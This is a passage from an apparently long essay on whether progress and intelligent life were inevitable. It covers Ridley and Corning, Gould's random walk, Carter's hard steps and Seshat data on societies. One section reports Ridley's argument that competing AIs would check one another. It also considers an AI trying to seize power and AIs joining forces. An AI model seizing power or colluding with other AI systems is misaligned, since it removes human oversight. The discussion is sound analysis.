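In Roberts and Ridley (2024), an interview by the historian Andrew Roberts, Ridley uses lunch in London as an example of order from below. He guesses that ten million people eat lunch there daily, and most decide what to have at the last minute. Yet the bread and avocados are nearly always there, although no "London lunch commissioner" sends them. A café that runs out of bread at noon orders more for the next day, and a wholesaler with too many avocados cuts the price. Both respond to small facts that no committee could collect in time. Ridley learned this way of thinking from Hayek and describes *The Evolution of Everything* as "very sort of Hayekian".

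Ridley has become less sure that people will let the process work. In 2010, after listing failed predictions of doom, he expected wars, depressions and natural disasters this century but was certain that technology and living standards would still advance. By 2024, his optimism about what people could achieve by 2050 was matched by "growing pessimism about how much of it we'll prevent". He blamed tariffs, heavy regulation and firms that use political connections to keep out competitors. His forecast therefore depends on choices, as Wright's does, but he mostly wants governments to interfere less.

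Ridley also admitted that he had been "too starry eyed" about social media. He had expected it to help people see one another's point of view, but he now thinks it has made polarisation worse. He said that printing and radio had mixed effects too, since wars followed printing and dictators used radio. This concession matters because the connections that help good ideas combine with others also help bad ones, and Ridley has no mechanism that works only for the good ones.

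Other critics complained that *The Rational Optimist* overlooked inequality. Ridley replied that about half the world's people lived in extreme poverty when he was born, and about 9% did by 2024. This is strong evidence that the gains didn't go only to the rich, but it doesn't show how countries divided the gains among their own citizens, a problem that already arose with Adam and Oz.

### Many AIs instead of one

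Ridley has applied the same ideas to AI. In 2015 he wrote that human beings came to dominate the world because of a change in how they connected with one another, rather than a change inside their heads. He expected machine intelligence to matter most "among the machines, not within the machines", and he called the Internet the true machine intelligence. He did not predict the enormous progress that large language models have since made within single systems. But those systems learned from the writing of millions of people, so his idea of a collective brain still partly explains their progress.

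In 2024 Ridley told Roberts that he feared bad policy more than AI, though one thing about the new systems "spooked" him. Chatbots sometimes make up claims, and if one ends up on the web, developers may use it to train the next model, which then repeats it with more confidence. Ridley thought this could create a runaway misinformation machine, but he doubted that it would. This would be the reverse of the Tasmanian case, because the network would go wrong by being too well connected to its own mistakes.

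By mid-2026 Ridley was also making an argument about AI safety. He expects "a whole ecosystem of different species of AI", in which rivals keep one another in check. "It's not it. It's them," he told a London conference, according to the Rational Optimist Society. He pointed out that viruses and great white sharks would kill us, but none of them takes over the world. McBride, in *New Podcast*, summarizes Ridley's thesis as "Use an AI to catch an AI" and says that no species takes over because they all compete for the same resources.

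This is a reasonable reply to people who assume there will be only one superintelligence. If several companies have systems of about equal ability, a system that tried to seize power would face others that might notice and resist. But the others could restrain it only if the systems stayed roughly equal and did not join forces.

Even then, the comparison with nature isn't very reassuring, because an ecosystem can stay in balance while some of its species die out. Competition among predators didn't save the dodo from sailors and the animals they brought. Competition among germs didn't stop smallpox either, which killed people for centuries until an international vaccination campaign eradicated it. To feel safe in Ridley's ecosystem, people would need a reason to think they will be among the species that last.

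### Corning's Synergism Hypothesis

Ridley's toolmakers stay separate and trade, but Corning is more interested in why separate things so often join into a larger whole, as cells did in animals. He proposed synergy as the answer in *The Synergism Hypothesis* (1983). He extended the idea in *Nature's Magic* (2003), which traces synergy from the Big Bang to the present, and in *Synergistic Selection* (2018), which has several chapters on human origins.

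Corning (2025) restates the hypothesis in *Evolution and the Fate of Humankind*. If a synergy helps the parts that produce it to survive and reproduce, natural selection favours the combination and the genes behind it. For example, emperor penguins that huddle through the Antarctic winter use 20 to 50% less energy than they would alone. Penguins that tend to huddle are therefore more likely to survive and pass the tendency on to their chicks.

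Corning therefore says that synergy causes cooperation and complexity. He admits this can look backwards, because the penguins have to huddle before they can get warm. But the first huddle could have been an accident, and huddling then lasted and spread because it saved energy.

We can write the condition as

W(AB) − W(A) − W(B) > C,

where W(A) and W(B) are what two parties achieve separately, W(AB) is what they achieve together, and C is the cost of combining, including the cost of stopping cheats. As with the salmon weir, each party must also end up better off than it was alone. The British biologist John Maynard Smith built a mathematical model of this kind of selection in 1982. He and Eörs Szathmáry later reached a similar explanation of the great steps in the history of life, and they acknowledged that Corning had got there first.

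Corning suggests several tests. A researcher can remove one part and see whether the benefit disappears, as it does when a car loses a wheel. She can also compare groups with loners, such as hyenas that hunt together with hyenas that hunt alone, or see what happens when conditions change. For example, penguins have no reason to huddle at noon in summer, and when no predators are around, animals in a herd still get parasites but gain no protection.

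### A cell and a campfire

Corning's main biological example is the complex cell, which appeared about 1.8 to 2 billion years ago. Such cells are on average 10,000 to 15,000 times larger than bacteria and need far more energy, which mitochondria supply. A liver cell has about 2,500 mitochondria, and a muscle cell may have several times as many. This partnership between cells and mitochondria also made possible a partnership among cells, because large, well-powered cells could specialise inside a body.

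The cell must feed thousands of mitochondria and copy them when it divides, and a mitochondrion that multiplies faster than its neighbours can spread even if this harms the cell. The mitochondria, meanwhile, can no longer live on their own. Selection kept the arrangement because the benefit of the extra energy outweighed these disadvantages. Bacteria are enormously successful without mitochondria, so the benefit depends on how an organism lives.

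In *Evolution and Ethics*, Corning (1997) imagines two foragers who can each collect enough firewood for half the night. If they share a fire, they stay warm all night, because one fire warms two people as well as it warms one. The fire also keeps predators away.

Suppose two foragers want a fire through a ten-hour night. Each can collect enough wood for five hours, and the effort is as bad for him as losing three hours of warmth. Alone, each gets five hours of warmth, a net gain of two after subtracting the effort. If they share a fire and both collect wood, each gets ten hours, a net gain of seven. If only one works, the fire lasts five hours and the idler gains five. He does better by helping, so nobody has to force him. But if ten people share the fire, two can collect all the wood it needs. The other eight then gain nothing by working, so the group needs a rota and someone to enforce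 it.

Corning thinks this happens at every level of life. Larger combinations need coordination and policing, which in human societies we call politics or management. He therefore treats government as one of the necessary burdens of complexity, whereas Ridley more often treats it as an obstacle.

Corning also uses synergy to explain human origins. Our ancestors in East Africa were about three feet tall and slow, and he thinks they survived on the ground by foraging in groups and defending themselves with digging sticks and perhaps stones. New habits came first and bodies suited to them evolved later, so that the species "in effect invented itself". This is plausible, but wooden sticks rarely survive for millions of years, and Corning says only that the early tools were "probably" of this kind.

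### Why he rejects a law of progress

Corning calls his hypothesis an economic theory because every trait's benefits have to outweigh the resources it uses. An organism spends energy on building and running its body, and its profit is the offspring it can raise. Complex traits have to meet the same test, as the tapeworm's loss of its gut shows.

For this reason, Corning rejects any inner law that pushes life towards greater complexity, including the one Spencer proposed. Such laws don't explain what complexity is for, or why about 99% of the species that ever lived are extinct. Corning's theory accounts for these extinctions because a combination that was useful for a million years can stop being useful when the climate changes. The theory explains why complexity grew in the past, but it doesn't imply that complexity will keep growing.

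It also doesn't make synergy good. Wolves that hunt together gain at the expense of the elk. Corning describes warfare as highly synergistic, and he counts global warming as a negative synergy, in which many people each benefit from burning fuel and together harm everyone. He is sometimes less careful in his slogans. He has written that "the arc of evolution bends toward synergy," which sounds very like the kind of law he rejects.

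Not all biologists accept that Corning solved the problem. He quotes Deborah Gordon, who wrote in 2007 that there might be a general theory of complex systems but "we don't have one yet", and replies that his has existed since 1983. Their hesitation is understandable, because he defines synergy so broadly that it can fit almost any successful combination after the fact. It includes cost-sharing, division of labour and tool use, among other things, and even effects that he says nobody can express in numbers. The theory is most convincing in cases like the penguins, where someone has measured the benefit and can say when it should disappear. Corning also claims that random genetic changes have had little influence on evolution. Most biologists would not accept this, and his argument about synergy doesn't depend on it.

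### "Unite or die"

The last part of Corning's 2025 book is a warning. He thinks humanity faces a survival crisis made up of climate change, pandemics, terrorism and the danger of a world war. He borrows the slogan "Unite or die" from the American Revolution. Each problem makes the others worse. For example, droughts and floods create refugees, and desperate countries may fight over what is left.

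Corning proposes a new social contract, which he calls the Fair Society. It would guarantee that everyone can meet fourteen basic needs, including food, water, sleep and physical safety. Beyond that, people would earn rewards for merit, and everyone would contribute a fair share in return. He also proposes stronger global governance under the rule of law, with a reformed United Nations and new agencies that have their own money and authority.

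Corning wants countries to keep their sovereignty rather than form a world state. They would negotiate contracts that offered them help in return for some limits, a method he calls "big carrot, small stick". His model for changing people's minds is the slow success of women's suffrage and American civil rights, where popular movements and capable leaders reinforced each other. He doesn't expect a single shock like the attack on Pearl Harbor to do it overnight. To those who think it is already too late, he replies that he would rather try and risk failure than accept it as certain.

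The goal behind all this is survival. In the 1997 essay he proposed "the survival and reproductive success of the greatest number" as a basis for ethics, in place of happiness. Nearly everyone wants to survive, so survival is a good starting point for agreement. But it is much too narrow a measure of progress, because a crowded and miserable world could score well on it.

### Trial and error, or a common plan?

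Corning doesn't name Ridley in the 2025 book, but he attacks the faith in markets that Ridley shares with Hayek. His best argument is that markets don't account for harm to other people. Suppose a factory owner saves $1 million by burning coal and does $3 million of damage, spread evenly over eight billion people. His share of the damage is far less than a cent. The café owner who orders too little bread loses customers and learns from it, but the factory owner has no such reason to stop. Competition between factories won't correct the error by itself.

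Ridley replies to environmentalists that growth often means using less. If an inventor halves the steel needed for a car, the economy grows and less ore has to be mined. He says the world now feeds more than twice as many people as in 1960, and gives each of them more food, from almost the same area of farmland. This is a good answer about land and steel, which people have reason to save because they pay for them, but not about the atmosphere, which factory owners can pollute for free unless a government charges them.

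Ridley's best argument against Corning is that the people in charge of a common plan won't know enough and won't stay impartial. An industry that depends on subsidies can spend some of them lobbying for more. Ridley, who says he used to earn money from fossil fuels, says wind and solar companies do this. Officials also have their own aims, and he blames officials for Britain's failure to deregulate after it left the European Union. A world agency could have all these faults, and there would be no rival agency to show people a better way.

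Corning's respect for sovereignty reduces that danger, but if each country negotiates its own contract, a country that profits from pollution can refuse to sign. If the agency can force it to sign, the agency starts to look like the central power that Ridley fears. Corning's theory doesn't resolve this problem. Selection could favour cooperation among early humans because there were many rival groups, but there is only one planet, so people would have to see the benefit of global cooperation in advance.

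Ridley's and Corning's positions are closer in practice than their slogans suggest. Corning wrote in 1997 that the views of society as a market and as a single organism are both partly right. Ridley regrets that governments have abandoned the trade talks that "progressively liberated trade" for most of his life. Those talks were deliberate collective action, and without them traders like Adam and Oz might have faced tariffs.

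Ridley's trial and error is hard to improve on when mistakes are small and fall on the people who make them, as with lunch. Corning's case is strongest for dangers like nuclear war, where the first error may leave nobody to learn from it.

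## Was the rise of complex life and intelligence likely, or lucky?

Wright thinks natural selection was almost bound to produce a species about as intelligent as ours. Bostrom's first objection to the Panglossian view is that the evolution of people from bacteria may have been luck. We can't tell from fossils alone whether it was, because very different processes can leave the same record of increasing complexity.

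### A random walk beside a wall

In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that complexity could have increased without anything pushing it up. The first living things were about as simple as life can be, so any descendants that differed much in complexity had to be more complex. Gould compared this with a drunk staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The drunk eventually falls into the gutter without aiming for it, because the wall blocks the other side.

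Suppose sixteen lineages start at complexity level 1, the lowest possible. At each step, half the lineages at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 1, where the other half stay put.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **After 1 step** | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **After 2 steps** | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
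| **After 3 steps** | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **After 4 steps** | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum rises at every step, and the average goes from 1 to about 2.2, even though no lineage above the wall was more likely to go up than down. Level 1 is still the most common at the end. Gould thought the history of life looks like this, since bacteria are still the most common organisms after more than three billion years.

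Berry notes in the London Review of Books that even Maynard Smith, who usually disagreed with Gould, accepted this point. The same point may apply to societies, because they began as small bands and could hardly have become simpler. But Berry adds that one adequate explanation doesn't exclude another. Gravity is enough to explain why a hammer hit the floor, but someone may also have thrown it.

Gould's argument is consistent with complex life being likely, because a random walk with enough lineages and enough time will reach any level of complexity. It gets there slowly, since going twice as far takes about four times as long. But a random walk gives no particular reason to expect intelligence, which is a problem for Wright, because a lineage can become complex in countless ways and most of them don't involve a large brain.

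### McShea's tests

Gould's random walk is a passive trend, a spread away from a lower limit. In a driven trend, something pushes in one direction across lineages. In 1994 the American biologist Daniel McShea set out three tests for telling them apart:

1. See what happens to the minimum. A push across all lineages should make even the simplest ones more complex, while a passive trend leaves some near the wall.
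2. Compare ancestors with their descendants, using only lineages far from the wall. In a driven trend, increases should clearly outnumber decreases.
3. Take smaller groups that live far from the wall and look at how their members vary. If each group has a long tail of unusually complex members, as the whole does, that suggests a push. If the groups lack such a tail, the wall probably produced the lopsided shape of the whole.

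Bacteria are still here, so the trend toward complexity across life as a whole looks passive on the first test, but some lineages could still have been driven toward complexity. McShea tested this in the backbones of mammals, measuring complexity by how much the vertebrae differ from one another. He found no general tendency for descendants to have more complex backbones than their ancestors.

Other researchers have found driven trends. In ammonoids, extinct squid relatives that had coiled shells, the seams between the shell's chambers became more intricate much more often than they became simpler. Many separate lineages of crustaceans evolved more specialised limbs. These results show that selection can push a particular part of the body towards complexity for a very long time. They don't show that selection pushes life as a whole towards complexity, or towards intelligence in particular.

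### The major transitions

Wright's side can reply that a few great changes mattered more than the average lineage. In 1995 Maynard Smith and Szathmáry listed eight major transitions, which they defined mainly as changes in how living things store and pass on information. The list runs from molecules that copy themselves gathering inside compartments, through the genetic code, complex cells, sex and many-celled bodies, to human language.

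After most of these transitions, things that once reproduced on their own could do so only as parts of something larger, as mitochondria now do. Once the parts have lost their independence, the lineage can't easily go back, which in effect raises its minimum complexity. The transitions therefore help to explain why complexity lasts, but not how often such transitions happen.

The list also isn't a series of steps leading to humans. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) explain in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that critics found no single definition that fits all eight entries. For example, people did not fuse into a larger organism when they acquired language. Later versions include only cases where separate individuals merge into a new one. Some of these, such as naked mole-rat colonies and the Portuguese man o' war, have nothing to do with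 human origins.

### How often evolution repeats itself

Convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits, is better evidence for Wright. Image-forming eyes have evolved perhaps forty times. The thylacine, an Australian marsupial predator, closely resembled a wolf, though the two are only distantly related. The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris collected many such cases in *Life's Solution* (2003) and concluded that once evolution begins, something like a human is nearly inevitable. Wright makes a similar argument about culture, noting that people built cities independently in the Middle East, China and Central America.

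Parts of human intelligence have also evolved more than once. Crows and octopuses both use tools, and Mills and colleagues point out that the last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was presumably a tiny worm. But only one species has built a technological civilisation. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that this, out of about 50 billion species that have existed, showed how unlikely our kind of intelligence is. The astronomer Carl Sagan answered that there may be many routes to it, which together can make it likely even if each one is unlikely.

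Convergence is also limited as evidence that complex life was likely. The animals that evolved eyes had all inherited complex cells and many of the same genes from a common ancestor. Forty origins of the eye therefore show that animals evolve eyes easily, but not that animals themselves evolve easily. Conway Morris's subtitle, *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*, is consistent with animals being rare even if eyes evolve easily once animals exist.

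### Every observer sees a success story

Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before intelligent observers evolve. Bostrom argues that observers on the remaining 0.1% would see what we see, a long and unbroken record of success. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some histories contain anyone to observe them.

We can put this in numbers with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how much better one of them predicts the evidence. Let Easy be the hypothesis that observers arise on 90% of living planets, and Hard the hypothesis that they arise on 0.1%. Given that someone is looking, the chance that life succeeded on that person's planet is 1 under either hypothesis:

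P(success | Easy, observer) / P(success | Hard, observer) = 1/1 = 1.

If the odds were even before, they are still even. But an alien who picked Earth at random from a catalogue of planets with life, and then found people on it, would have a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.001, or 900 to 1 in favour of Easy.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that there are enough living planets to make the existence of observers practically certain under both hypotheses. A million would be enough. If there were only ten, the chance of any observers would be about 1% on Hard and nearly 100% on Easy, so their existence would favour Easy by about 100 to 1.

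The second assumption is that we shouldn't favour a hypothesis just because it implies more observers. Some philosophers think we should, and they call this rule the self-indication assumption. It would bring back the ratio of 900 to 1, because Easy has 900 times as many inhabited planets. But Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, point out that the rule also makes us almost certain, without any evidence from astronomy, that the universe is enormous or infinite. It also favours absurd theories as long as they imply enough people. These are good reasons to hesitate over the rule, though philosophers haven't agreed on an alternative that avoids strange results of its own.

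*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) rejects the neutral verdict for abiogenesis (the origin of life from non-living matter) with a different argument. It argues that we should assess the evidence from the standpoint of Earth before life began, when it was a typical planet of its kind. Starting from even odds, it then gives a probability above 91% that life starts quickly on such planets. But we are discussing Earth because life did begin here, so treating it as a random sample ignores the selection effect.

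Bostrom's objection removes the bare record's apparent support for Easy, but it doesn't support Hard. He adds that examining the record in detail might get around the selection effect. The useful details are those our existence didn't require. We needed complex cells to evolve only once, so a second, independent origin would be evidence that they evolve easily. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply this reasoning to multicellular life, which arose more than forty times and so can't be astronomically rare once complex cells exist. Dates can also be evidence, because we needed life to begin, but perhaps not as early as it did.

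### Carter's hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence is rare, based on when humans appeared. Earth was then about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun's main lifetime is about 10 billion years. Those figures are surprisingly close, given that one depends on biology and the other on nuclear physics. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, Carter reasoned, we should have appeared when Earth was younger. He thought it more likely that intelligence usually takes far longer than a star's lifetime, so that it never evolves on most planets and often appears late in the star's life on the few where it does.

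His model supposes that intelligence requires *n* hard steps, one after another, within a habitable period *T*. Each step would take much longer than *T* on average. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, their dates are like *n* points scattered at random along a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, so we expect the *k*-th step at about

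*kT*/(*n* + 1).

Imagine a burglar with one hour to open four combination locks in order by guessing, where each lock takes 100 hours on average. Only about one burglar in 2.4 billion will succeed. Those who do will open the locks at about 12, 24, 36 and 48 minutes on average, with 12 minutes to spare. If each lock took 10,000 hours instead, there would be far fewer successful burglars, but their average times would be the same. So we can infer something from the spacing about how many hard steps there were, but very little about how hard they were.

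If the window is 10 billion years, we arrived about halfway through, which fits one hard step. But scientists now expect the brightening Sun to end complex life much sooner, so the window is more like 5 or 6 billion years. That puts our arrival about 80% of the way through, which best fits four steps, because the last of four steps is expected, on average, four-fifths of the way through. The fit is loose, because individual steps can fall far from their expected dates.

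Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate how hard the steps were. One version of their model covered the origin of life, complex cells and intelligence. For each step, they initially gave equal weight to every tenfold range of average times, from a few minutes to ten billion billion years. They then accounted for the fact that we could only observe a planet where all three happened in time. Before they used the dates of the steps on Earth, the model gave a 27% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. With the dates, that probability fell to about 0.2%, and the model gave a 94% probability that the chance is below one in a trillion.

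The first result is more convincing than the second. A step that took two billion years is unlikely to have an average of one million, so the dates count against fast steps. But they can't distinguish slow steps from immensely slow ones, because both would look the same to any survivor. The probability given to "one in a trillion" therefore depends mostly on the longest average times the model allows at the start. If no step could take more than 40 billion years on average, the same method would give a 10% probability that intelligence has better than a one-in-ten chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a low limit is unreasonable because so little is known about how these steps happened. They may be right, but the limit of ten billion billion years is also arbitrary.

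### Did life start early because it starts easily?

The origin of life is the step where timing gives the most encouragement. If life starts at an average rate λ, and has to start before the present time *t*_now for us to be here, one way to write the probability density of its starting at time *t* is

λe^(−λ*t*) / (1 − e^(−λ*t*_now)).

When λ is tiny, this levels off at 1/*t*_now instead of falling to zero, because of the selection effect. Suppose Earth became habitable 4.4 billion years ago and life began 0.2 billion years later. That date is about eight times as likely under the best-fitting rate as under an extremely slow one. This is useful evidence, but someone who started out 99% sure that life is rare would still think it probably is.

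The strength of the evidence depends on how one corrects for the selection effect. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) compares the formula above with one from the astronomer David Kipping, which uses the whole period in which life could have started rather than the time up to now. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), Kipping uses microfossils 3.7 billion years old to calculate odds of at least 3 to 1 in favor of a fast start. The odds rise to 13 to 1 if the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago, as a recent estimate suggests. He adds that planets like the early Earth may be rare. Even if life starts easily, the later steps may be hard.

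### Late because the air wasn't ready?

Mills and colleagues challenge Carter's model more directly. They agree that five popular candidates for hard steps look unique and fairly evenly spaced in time: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. But they offer two explanations for this uniqueness that don't require the steps to be improbable.

The first is that evidence disappears. About 100 million years ago, an amoeba called *Paulinella* took in a photosynthesising bacterium, as the ancestor of plants did more than a billion years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know that this had happened twice.

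The second is that the first success can prevent others. Established organisms may eat or outcompete any newcomer. They can also destroy the conditions that allowed them to evolve, as when photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen that would have stopped life from starting again.

Mills and colleagues argue that humans evolved late because Earth took a long time to become habitable for us. People can live permanently only where there is more than about half of today's oxygen. The atmosphere didn't reach that level reliably until about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history so far had passed. Complex cells need much less oxygen, but they too couldn't evolve until there was some.

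This is a good answer to Carter's assumption that nothing could have delayed us, but it leaves open whether the rise in oxygen was lucky. Mills and colleagues suggest that oxygen was bound to rise eventually once photosynthesis had evolved. They accept that if it wasn't, there would still be hard steps, but they would be geological. They present their model as an alternative to test, and don't claim to have refuted Carter's.

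Watson's reply later that year, *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025), adds the delays to Carter's model. If the planet needed a total of Δ years to change before later steps could happen, the expected date of the last step becomes (*nT* + Δ)/(*n* + 1). With *T* at 5.7 billion years and Δ at 1.5 billion, the best fit falls from four hard steps to two or three. Watson suggests oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and then human beings. He sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years, so oxygen explains little of the final delay. The economist Robin Hanson also thinks the model can work with fewer hard steps if delays filled some of the time, in *Life Without Hard Steps* on his blog Overcoming Bias.

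*Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) describes Australian microfossils, which may mean complex cells appeared hundreds of millions of years earlier than thought. If complex cells appeared soon after there was enough oxygen, they look less like a lucky accident. But a short wait on one planet is weak evidence that they were likely, for the same reason as with the origin of life.

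Other planets offer a better test, because we didn't have to evolve on them. Watson expects that astronomers will almost certainly not find another atmosphere like ours, rich in oxygen made by living things. Mills and colleagues expect such atmospheres to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Oxygen can also build up without life, so finding it alone wouldn't settle the question, but oxygen together with methane would be much harder to explain without life.

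### Would an easy past be good news?

An easy past is awkward for the progress argument, even though it might seem to be what the argument needs. Hanson called whatever stops lifeless matter from turning into a civilisation that spreads among the stars the Great Filter. If every step up to our own civilisation is easy, we have to explain why we see none that have spread. One possible explanation is that civilisations tend to destroy themselves before they spread, in which case the filter lies ahead of us. If the early steps were very hard, we don't need self-destruction to explain why we see no such civilisations.

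In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) propose that the two main obstacles are in our past, namely the genetic code and symbolic language. The genetic code is useless without machinery to read it, and in living cells that machinery is itself built from coded instructions. The two therefore had to develop together, and the paper argues that language posed a similar problem. This is a conjecture about why the steps were hard, and it doesn't measure how hard they were. The early date of life is also some evidence against it. If these were the only two hard steps, the first was equally likely to happen at any time in the 4.4 billion years between the first oceans and the first language, so the chance that it happened in the first 0.2 billion years is about 5%.

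Mills and colleagues reply that the silence may not need explaining, because astronomers have searched so little of the sky. For now, then, nobody can infer humanity's prospects from how likely it was to evolve. Whether a species was lucky or almost bound to appear, it could still have a safe future or wipe itself out.

### Wright, Dennett and purpose

Wright also supports his suggestion of a larger purpose by comparing the biosphere to an organism growing from an egg into a working whole. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that natural selection is a mindless procedure that can produce designs without a designer, and that it doesn't follow from our having evolved that producing us was its purpose. Wright later reported that Dennett had conceded in an interview that evolution shows signs of a higher purpose. Dennett replied that Wright had misread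 him. He had agreed only that a strong enough resemblance between evolution and a growing organism would be evidence of purpose, not that the resemblance is that strong. In *Michael Shermer and Robert Wright on evolution and “purpose”* (2017), the biologist Jerry Coyne complains that Wright never specifies what the purpose is. Coyne sees human intelligence as a one-off, like the elephant's trunk.

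Dennett's argument is stronger. An egg grows into a hen because its ancestors' eggs did the same, and eggs that failed to do so left no descendants. Earth's biosphere did not descend from earlier biospheres, and nobody has found a population of rival biospheres for selection to act on. Donoghue and colleagues report that some researchers think selection can favour stable chemical cycles across a whole planet. If those researchers are right, this might explain why a biosphere lasts, but a biosphere can last without minds, since microbes ran Earth's chemical cycles for billions of years before minds existed.

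## Have larger and richer societies made life better and less violent?

Gould's wall could explain the growth of societies as well as of organisms. Societies leave ruins, coins and tax records all over the world, so historians can compare hundreds of them and check separately whether people in larger societies lived better and whether they killed one another less. Societies have been growing in size and organisation for thousands of years, but clear gains in welfare began about two centuries ago, and researchers still disagree about whether war has declined.

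### Measuring 414 societies

In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (2018), Turchin, Currie and colleagues used Seshat, a database they built with the help of historians and archaeologists. They picked three areas in each of ten world regions, one where centralised government appeared early, one late and one in between. For each century from the beginnings of farming to about 1900, they recorded which independent political unit held each area, from villages to empires. This gave them 414 societies. They recorded 51 facts about each one, such as its population and whether it had judges, roads, writing or coins, and grouped the facts into nine characteristics.

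They then looked for the single weighted average that captures most of the differences between societies, a method called principal component analysis. One overall mark similarly summarises pupils' results well if those who are good at algebra are nearly always good at physics and chemistry too. The average captured 77% of the variation, whereas it would have captured little more than a ninth if the nine characteristics had been unrelated. Societies with large populations nearly always had more ranks of officials, more kinds of records and better roads. Equations fitted to data from the rest of the world predicted the characteristics of North American societies very well, but did badly in Southeast Asia and Oceania, where there were few societies to test.

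The complexity of societies mostly rose over time, though it also declined many times, sometimes dramatically. People in Italy kept writing and coins after Rome fell, which would have made it easier to build large states again. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* notes that increases in complexity seem to have been more common than decreases, which is the sign of a driven trend in McShea's second test. So there is some evidence of a driven trend in societies, though not in life as a whole.

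The measure is biased because it counts the things that states have. The Aranda of Australia had extremely complicated rules about who could marry whom, which add nothing to their score. Turchin and colleagues also stress that a more complex society isn't necessarily a better one.

### Horses, iron and grain

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, used data on 373 societies to test 17 possible reasons societies grew larger and more complex, in more than 100,000 combinations. They checked how well each combination in one century predicted a society's size, hierarchy and government in the next, after accounting for what those already were. This helps separate causes from effects, because roads that appear only after an empire has grown won't predict its growth.

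Two kinds of cause predicted all three measures, namely warfare and agriculture. The best predictor was the spread of iron and cavalry, followed by other military technology, the productivity of farming and the time since people had adopted it. Markets, money, irrigation and public works dropped out of the best models. For size, the best equation was

Scale_next = −0.24 + 1.2 Scale − 0.04 Scale² + 0.10 Agri + 0.00002 AgriLag + 0.16 IronCav.

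Scale combines population, territory and the size of the largest settlement, and each additional point means a tenfold increase. Agri is farmland yield, AgriLag is the number of years since farming began, and IronCav is 0 before iron and cavalry arrive and 2 once both are present. Their arrival therefore adds 0.32 points in the first century, which roughly doubles a society's size, and the effect builds up over later centuries. The squared term slows growth as societies get larger, so they eventually settle at a new level.

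Cavalry is especially good evidence because it was invented by stateless herders on the steppe north of the Black Sea, not by empires. Very large empires then appeared in each major part of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry arrived there. Something similar happened much faster in Hawaii, where several chiefdoms shared the islands until one ruler, Kamehameha I, acquired Western weapons and conquered the rest. Farming was necessary for very large states but not sufficient. In 23% of the regions where farming was common by 500 BCE, no large state emerged before 1500 CE.

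These results fit poorly with explanations based on mutual benefit. If people had formed larger societies mainly to share the gains from trade and canals, markets and canals should have predicted growth. Fukuyama's view that war caused much of the growth in cooperation fits the results better. Wright can accept part of this, since an army is a large cooperative project, but these tests give little support to his claim that the prospect of shared gains also produced much of the growth.

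Ridley has a better defence, because he is explaining wealth and invention rather than the size of states. An emperor who conquered two free trading cities and taxed their trade out of existence would score higher on Scale than the cities had. The tests are also crude, because they record whether a society had marketplaces but not how much people bought there, and a century is a long time in which to look for the effects of trade. Turchin and colleagues think that markets and public works probably helped to hold large societies together once war and farming had created them. They also counted better farming separately, though a better harvest is the kind of gain that people can share.

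A state that grew because its neighbours had cavalry needed soldiers, horses and taxes. It had no particular reason to make its peasants healthier.

### Two exceptional centuries

The evidence that ordinary people's lives have improved since about 1800 is very strong. The early figures below are reconstructed from patchy records, and the recent ones come from the United Nations and the World Bank.

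| | Around 1800 | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| **Life expectancy at birth, world** | about 30 years | about 73 years (2024) |
| **Children who die before the age of five** | more than 40% | under 4% (2023) |
| **People in extreme poverty** | about three quarters | about 10% (2025) |

At the child mortality rates of 1800, parents of five children could expect to lose two of them before the age of five. At today's rates, about five in six of these families would lose none. Poor countries gained too. Even the lowest national life expectancy is now above 50 years, higher than that of any country in 1800.

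The poverty figures are the least certain, because most people in 1800 grew, built or gathered much of what they used, and it is hard to put a price on that. The economic anthropologist Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan argued in 2023 that extreme poverty was not normal before the modern period and that colonial rule caused a lot of it. If they are right, part of the later fall in poverty was a recovery from the harm done by colonial rule. That objection doesn't apply to child deaths, which were very common nearly everywhere.

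Progress hasn't been steady either. Life expectancy fell by more than a year and a half during the COVID-19 pandemic before it recovered, and extreme poverty has fallen more slowly since about 2015.

Macaulay replied to Southey near the start of this rise, and he was right to expect more improvement. A Roman who made the same argument in AD 150, citing good roads and a well-run empire, would have been wrong for centuries.

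### What farming did to people's bones

The main evidence on health before about 1800 comes from skeletons. Hunger or serious illness in childhood can interrupt growth and leave grooves in the tooth enamel, and long infections scar the bones. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, the anthropologist George Armelagos and his colleagues compared people who lived before and after the local switch to intensive maize farming, around AD 1150. The farmers had about 50% more enamel defects and three times as many bone lesions from infection. Their estimated life expectancy at birth was 19 years, compared with 26 for the earlier people. Researchers found similar declines at many other sites, and in 1987 the geographer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history.

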